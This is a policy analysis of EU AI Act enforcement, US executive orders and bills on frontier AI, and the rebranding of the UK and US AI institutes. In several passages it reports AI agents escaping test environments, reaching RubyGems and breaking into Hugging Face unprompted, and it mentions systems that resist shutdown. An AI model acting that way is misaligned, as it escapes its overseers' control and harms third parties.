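The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to offer an AI system for generating sexualised images of real people. This followed an outcry after xAI's chatbot, Grok, briefly generated such images, including of Sweden's deputy prime minister. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the safeguards do not reliably prevent them. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. Fines for breaking the ban can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on frontier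 models.

Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the ban on sexualized deepfakes took effect, a German think tank found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps the same day, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

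### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* estimates that the maximum for OpenAI would have been a little under 400 million euros on 2025 figures. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company whose revenue is growing quickly, losing a market of about 450 million people is probably a greater threat than the fine. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

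On 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than thirty providers, some of them Chinese, and covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests show it now expects companies to have their paperwork in order. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models.

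The system's first known failure concerned incident reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later admitted that OpenAI did not send the report the Act requires. The reporting duty was already in force that month, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The original law included this gap to give companies a year to adjust.

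In the autumn, the Commission turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent its own requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It was unclear in October whether these were simple requests or the stronger kind that the Commission makes by formal decision, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which of them had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since.

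ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, explained the follow-up to journalists in Lisbon. She said that companies do report incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing. Her remarks point to a weakness that fines cannot fix, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

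The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had announced no formal case, finding or fine. Such procedures usually take months or years, so this pace was not slow by EU standards.

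### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will run into the limits of the Act's scope, which exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Several lawyers think the exemption covers models that broke out during internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale, and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

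Officials have given more than one answer about when the Act's rules apply to a model. According to Soares, the Commission held in September that a provider's duties begin with a model's main training run and last until the company retires it. A month later a Commission official took the narrower position that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, calls this interpretation broad and expects it to lead to the first legal fights. People familiar with the planned proceedings gave Bloomberg a third theory, that the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

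The third theory looks the most promising for the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use, so the Commission would not have to show that an escaped agent had reached Europe. It would still have to explain why a company owes that duty for a model it has never offered there. If the Commission fines either company, EU judges will probably have to decide.

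If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission has strong powers over the models people can buy but weak ones over the newest models, which companies test and use internally for months before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also points out that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the fault or moved to a different model. He would rather regulators spell out in advance what they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved a safety problem.

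### Who checks what companies declare

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model comes from the model's provider. The provider counts the training operations, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results against its own tiers and reports the incidents. According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected to this dependence in the November open letter to EU leaders and called for full enforcement, which they said would also benefit European companies.

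Self-declaration works tolerably well for tax authorities because they can audit a return and punish a false one. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to obtain access to a model and run its own evaluations, as Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has stressed. He and Pandit both think the Office needs more people and technical expertise to use that power. The RubyGems case supports the letter better than any general argument about trust, because the Office was relying on a declaration that OpenAI never made.

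Regulators also need access to the models, which money alone would not secure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access while American export restrictions were in place. An EU official conceded to AFP that this could happen again, according to ZDFheute, which adds that the Commission was not considering a ban on any model at the time. European regulators can keep an American model off their market without Washington's help, but they may need that help to examine it.

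### Retreat or repair

The strongest evidence for retreat lies outside the AI Act. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people sue for harm caused by AI systems. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. That same week, Vice President Vance spoke against European regulation in Paris. But Kraus notes that France had begun to question the directive well before Trump's election, so American pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

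The directive never became law, so its withdrawal took away no existing right, but the gap it was meant to fill has since become more visible. Pandit warns that if an AI agent hacks a company, it is not always clear whether the agent's developer or its user is liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates individuals and not businesses. Gori points out that a manufacturer can also argue under that directive that the product left the manufacturer's control against its will. Four members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, have asked the Commission for a new AI liability law.

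The results of lobbying are the second piece of evidence. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. The EU delayed the rules by sixteen months for most high-risk uses and by a year for products, but it did not delay the duties for models. The American government has also lobbied against the Act's implementation. If that pressure had decided the timetable, the frontier-model duties should have been the first to slip, because they affect American companies most directly.

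Pressure could still make officials slower or more timid in using powers they formally hold. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States does affect enforcement. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would test how far the Commission is willing to provoke him. The Commission's decision, which Bloomberg reports is due by January, will be better evidence of whether pressure is affecting enforcement than anything in the Omnibus.

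The argument that the delays repaired the Act rests on the reasons given in the Omnibus, and the evidence supports at least one of them. In December 2026 Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities that the Act had required by August 2025, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. If the high-risk duties had begun on time, parts of the EU would have had nobody to enforce them. But the governments that failed to appoint regulators also had a vote on the extension, so the delay partly rewarded them for causing it.

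Late guidance does not always force a delay. The Code of Practice also missed its deadline, but the EU kept the start date for model duties. The comparison is imperfect because a few dozen companies needed the Code, most of them with large legal departments, whereas the high-risk rules reach hospitals, banks, employers and manufacturers of all sizes. Still, the EU held the most powerful developers to a tight schedule, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of resolve.

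Officials seem to be using the extra time. The Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to test the template, according to Uuk. If the standards and the missing authorities also arrive, the postponement will have been mostly a repair, although some systems will have gone on sale before the rules applied. If they do not, governments that want more time will need to pass another amendment, because the dates no longer depend on readiness.

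## What was left of US federal policy after the 2023 executive order was revoked

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the main federal policy on frontier models, along with a batch of other orders. This took no new legislation, whereas the EU could postpone parts of its AI Act only by passing another law. The duty that Biden's order placed on developers ended that day, but most of the guidance that agencies had finished under it stayed in use.

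### What the 2023 order did

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and only a few of its pages dealt with frontier models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

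Any company developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the training run. It also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The order gave the federal standards agency, NIST, 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real-world events, and self-replication.

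The compute threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any cluster of chips with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. The rule therefore let officials see who could train a covered model before anyone had done so.

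Biden's authority for the reporting requirements came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to check whether industry can meet national defence needs. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department justified applying the law to AI models by citing AI's use in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software. Using the Act this way was somewhat controversial, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. It also limited the policy. Nothing in the order let officials delay a model if its developer reported an alarming test result.

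### What ended, what continued and what never began

By January 2025 agencies had finished much of the work the order assigned them on reports, recommendations and research programmes, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected those items to stay in place unless agencies replaced them. MG+M's *Revocation of Executive Order 14110* notes that NIST had already published its guidance on generative AI. The revocation stopped unfinished rules and the submission of safety test results.

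The reporting duty was vulnerable because it rested on the order alone. Commerce proposed a regulation for it on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The comment period closed 101 days before Trump took office, and Commerce issued no final rule.

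Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The review included work that agencies had already finished, and some of that work changed.

| Outcome | Part of the 2023 order | What became of it |
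|---|---|---|
| Ended | Reports on training runs and red-team results | Stopped on 20 January 2025 |
| Ended | Reports on large computing clusters | Stopped the same day |
| Continued under another name | The US institute, which the Commerce Department set up to help carry out the order | CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI since autumn 2026 |
| Continued under another name | Budget office memos on how agencies buy and use AI | The office replaced them in April 2025 |
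| Continued unchanged | NIST's guidance on generative AI | Complete before the revocation, and voluntary |
| Never took effect | Regulation requiring quarterly reports from developers | Proposed September 2024, never final |
| Never took effect | Regulation requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs | Proposed January 2024, never final |

The end of the reporting duty is a reversal as defined here, because the federal government did not replace it with anything equivalent. California's law later required developers to give the state some similar information. The immediate loss was probably small, since few if any released models had passed 10^26 operations by January 2025. But developers were already planning larger runs, so the duty ended shortly before it would have become useful.

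Trump left at least one of Biden's technology orders in place. Friedman (2025) reported in *Trump keeps Biden’s second major cyber EO alive for now* that a cybersecurity order from Biden's last week in office was still in force.

### The Action Plan and the campaign against state laws

Order 14179 gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write the AI Action Plan, which they published in July 2025. The plan listed more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, according to CIO Dive. It placed no duties on developers, but it recommended that the US institute evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which continued one part of Biden's approach with the companies' consent. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award money.

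That second recommendation mattered because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that same month against blocking most state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so when Trump tried to block such laws in December 2025, he used the indirect means available to him.

Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to sue over state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Agencies were also to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received them. Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and a state's own purchases of AI, but not for frontier safety.

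Two clauses directly concern frontier developers. The Commerce Department had to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, the most likely ground for challenging laws like California's. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Trump was thus open to a new federal reporting duty if it would override state laws, eleven months after he had ended an earlier one.

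All of these methods need the agreement of a judge, a commission or Congress. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns bias in decisions about people, so a win would not settle whether states can regulate catastrophic risk.

### The order of June 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials could no longer treat frontier models as only an economic opportunity. On 21 May, Trump abandoned a draft order with a 90-day review window, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a version with a 30-day window in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR,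 2026).

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review works under the order, number 14409. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, develops classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. Its director decides which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

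The 30 days of government access are counted back from a model's release to the partners. Some summaries, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, instead count them from public release. If the partners received a model a month before the public, officials could get access up to two months before the public.

Officials cannot require developers to take part, penalise those that stay away, or delay a model that does badly. Section 3(c) bars interpreting the scheme as authorising mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, had not specifically requested money to run it in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026)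 indicates that the clearinghouse nevertheless opened by late July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

The ban on licensing applies only to that section of the order, and Trump did not change agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its newest models. The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip shipments to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the directive extended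 a law on transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

It is unclear whether the directive strengthened or weakened the voluntary scheme. Developers now know that Commerce can act without their consent, which gives them a reason to cooperate early and stay on good terms. But a developer that shows officials a dangerous ability may be giving them grounds for a directive. Companies' behaviour would show which effect is larger, but the reviews are confidential.

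In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the classified tests because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She also objects that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria. This would add time to an already short window, but it would address a real weakness, because a company refused partner status currently has no standard to appeal to.

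### The two orders compared

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the 2023 order. The orders are most alike on cyber defence and least alike in what they require of developers.

| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Those that reach a classified threshold for cyber ability |
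| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures, test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who leads | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA |
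| Clusters and foreign customers | Reports on clusters; rules proposed for cloud companies | Not covered |
| Testing standards | Public guidance from NIST | Classified tests |
| Government's own systems | Pilot projects using AI to find software flaws | Binding directives to agencies; a clearinghouse for flaws |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, with licensing expressly ruled out |

Unlike the 2023 order, the 2026 order is voluntary, sets no public standards and covers only the danger of hacking. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report their tests for that ability. The 2026 order also drops early notice, so a developer that uses a model internally for months before planning any release need not show it to anyone.

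The new scheme goes further in one respect, because access to a model lets officials test for things the company did not look for. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the change, since the US institute already had voluntary agreements to test them. But the NSA has experience with cyberattacks that a standards agency lacks.

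Biden's reporting requirement might have helped with the event that prompted the new order. It covered test results on finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that made Mythos alarming. If training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic would have had to send those results to the Commerce Department while it was still developing the model. Officials might then have had more warning than the three days between the announcement and the emergency meeting with bank leaders. But they would have had only a report, and patching the flaws would still have required the model or the company's help.

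The difference in tone is also political. White House officials said they worked "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to what they called Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST. Trump's order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to, and it is unclear how a criminal law written for human intruders applies to that.

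### A new name and a new task force

On 29 September 2026, the same day as the White House accord, Trump signed the order that put the term "super intelligence" into official use. According to commentary on Mondaq, the order does not apply to older documents or change any statute. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of the term and assess whether it should replace the legal definition of AI.

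If Congress adopted that definition, it could widen or narrow every federal law that depends on the old one. It could also conflict with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The president's use of "super intelligence" covers even a spam filter, while the bill uses nearly the same word for something much more dangerous. The bill would ban the release of systems that can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut them down.

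Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs the Treasury, the NSA or CISA, which lead the review scheme, or the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute and issued the directive against Anthropic. The force could bring these efforts together, but it could also become another body that advises on frontier models without authority over them.

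### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress could pass a law giving officials the powers that neither order contains. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four others, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November the bill had eleven co-sponsors.

*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes proposed duties that grow with the developer's size. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A company with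 more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a federally licensed verifier with continuing access to its records. A verifier that judged a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on fresh findings, and the company could challenge it at a hearing and in court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could be acceptable at a level of danger that would rule out a less useful one.

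Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this emergency power. This limit looks like a response to the events of June 2026. Companies would get a hearing, a written reason and an end date, none of which Anthropic could count on under an unpublished directive. The limit might not prevent another such directive, though, because Commerce could cite export-control grounds instead.

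Trahan may go ahead with her rewrite of the bill without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. That would make the bill stronger but remove the best evidence that Republicans would vote for it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes similar duties on testing, safety plans, whistleblowers and incidents, for developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. The main difference is in how the government could stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act. Anthropic, which had to switch off its newest models in June, has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, but the requirement would also protect smaller rivals and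 any company that was merely in a dispute with the White House. Going to court would be slower, and a judge would have to decide a technical question with little time to prepare.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Imminent catastrophic risk |
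| Anthropic's draft | Private draft shared with members of Congress | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu plans to press for it | Secretary of Homeland Security | An AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
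| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses in September | Congress, through a ban on release and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | The system's abilities |

These proposals differ most in how early they would let the government act. Sanders and Casar would let it act on what a system can do, before the system has done anything. Obernolte and Trahan would have it wait until a danger is imminent. Lieu would have it order a shutdown once a system had caused a disaster, though he would also require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have been a reportable loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but the secretary could have halted the model only after finding that it was about to do far more damage than it did. Baker Botts notes that no incident the laboratories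 have disclosed came near the billion-dollar or mass-casualty thresholds.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, and Trahan has another, according to Crowell & Moring. Courts can enforce this liability without a regulator, but only after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to an agent.

Chip export controls are changing separately from the rest of federal AI policy, and faster. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have controlled worldwide sales of advanced chips, and that December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. After a scandal at Nvidia in November,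 leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Commerce has also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, a problem similar to one Biden tried to address through cloud companies in 2023.

### What the midterms changed

The Democratic victories of 3 November changed who sets the agenda in Congress more than what can become law. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it, which gives Trahan a natural opportunity to replace the text.

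With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would then need eleven Republican senators and, on the House count so far, about 31 Republican representatives. The 99 to 1 vote of 2025 shows that Republicans will defy the White House on AI, but voting to protect state laws is easier for them than voting for a federal regulator.

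Trump has given little sign that he would sign a strong bill. The accord he and the six companies signed says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". A narrower bill on incident reporting or the US institute is more likely to become law than one creating a licensing regime.

Democrats can do more through oversight, which doesn't need the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and call executives to testify, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, Congress may learn details of the summer's break-ins that neither executive order would have revealed. A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, plans to investigate the causes of incidents and help write bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won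 a House seat and wants federal fines and independently verified safety standards.

### Whether policy made by executive order can accumulate

The record since 2023 suggests that work done under an executive order can last, but that a duty resting on the order alone will not survive a successor who opposes it. NIST had finished its guidance, so nobody had to defend it. The AI Safety Institute had staff and agreements and was useful to the new administration, which kept it under a new name. The reporting duty rested only on Biden's order, so companies had little reason to keep reporting once the order was revoked.

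Commerce ran out of time to finalize the rule, partly because it was slow to propose it. A final regulation would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to give reasons and often has to take comments before it withdraws one. But the diffusion rule shows that this protection is unreliable. Commerce issued that rule in Biden's last days in office, and the new administration announced its end within four months, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

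Cybersecurity is the exception. Biden's second cyber order survived the transition, and the 2026 clearinghouse has the same goal as the 2023 pilot projects, which is to use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Presidents of both parties want secure government networks, so a new president has less reason to discard a predecessor's work. This agreement seems to matter more to a policy's survival than its legal form does, and it makes the cyber parts of the 2026 order the most likely to outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029.

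The voluntary review is more vulnerable because it depends on willing officials and companies, and a single order can end it. Congress is not yet set to preserve it, since neither the published summary of the FRONTIER Act nor the account of Anthropic's draft includes a government review before release. Both rely on outside evaluators instead.

The ideas in the 2023 order have lasted better than the duties it imposed. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations lost its federal force in January 2025, but it reappeared in California's law and then in the FRONTIER Act, a bill with a Republican lead sponsor. Obernolte and Trahan would also bring back compulsory reports to the Commerce Department and add fines and a power to stop a model. If their bill or a similar one passes, the 2023 order will look like an early version of it. So far, the only federal official who has blocked a frontier model did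 it with a private letter under a 2018 export law.

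## What the renaming of the UK and US institutes changed

President Trump kept the US AI Safety Institute when he cancelled the order it served, but his administration has renamed it twice. The US and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other in 2025. Kraus and Rachovitsa took this as a sign of retreat. Whether they were right depends on what each institute studied, spent, tested and published before and after the change.

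### The names and the official reasons

Britain launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. At the Bletchley summit in November, ministers made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, to examine advanced models before and after release. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended without Britain signing its declaration, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's present name, the AI Security Institute. The government said it changed the name because the institute should concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

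The US Commerce Department announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit and housed it in NIST. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The institute's standards and agreements had always been voluntary, which made the complaint odd. FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same.

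The renamed US institute's tasks support that judgement. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it was to help companies write voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. Its most distinctive tasks were to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in rival countries' models, and to guard against what the administration saw as overreach by foreign regulators.

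The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is even less informative about the work. The stated reason in the order behind it, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order applies the term to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes, so the institute's subject did not change.

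| | UK, before February 2025 | UK, since | US, before June 2025 | US, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Test advanced models; study misuse, loss of control and effects on society | Officially, serious risks with security implications | Test advanced models; develop voluntary guidance | Much the same, plus foreign models and foreign regulation |
| Topics dropped | None | Bias and freedom of speech | None | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" as skills expected of partner scientists |
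| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce | About $80 million a year; another £120 million in the autumn 2026 Budget | Up to $10 million in its first year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | More than 100 technical experts in October 2026 | One director, from February 2024 to February 2025 | Two heads left in 2026; an acting one since July |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary access from leading developers | The same, plus a wider research agreement with Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic; Scale AI for building tests | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in 2026 |
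| Models tested | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with the US institute | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, among others | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with the UK institute | Chinese models in public; American ones in private |
| Published results | Joint reports on those two models | Continuing | Joint reports on the same two models | Halted in June 2026 |

The American institute's budget has barely changed in three years, while the British institute's funding keeps growing. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary, lists an extra £120 million for the British institute, more than a decade of the American institute's funding. The same Budget gave £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access, so the initiative will depend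 on the goodwill of two companies whose products may themselves pose biosecurity risks.

### What the British institute found after the change

Some of the AI Security Institute's recent work is clearly security research. It measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly how long defenders have after a company first shows a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model before criminals can run a comparable model on their own machines, where no developer can cut them off. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos, announced in April 2026, defenders had until some time between August and November.

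Other projects fit the label less well. The institute published a study in *Science* of how conversational models change people's political opinions, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Further training for persuasion and instructions on how to argue increased a model's influence more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company could cause this kind of harm without any hostile outsider, by making its product more persuasive for ordinary commercial reasons.

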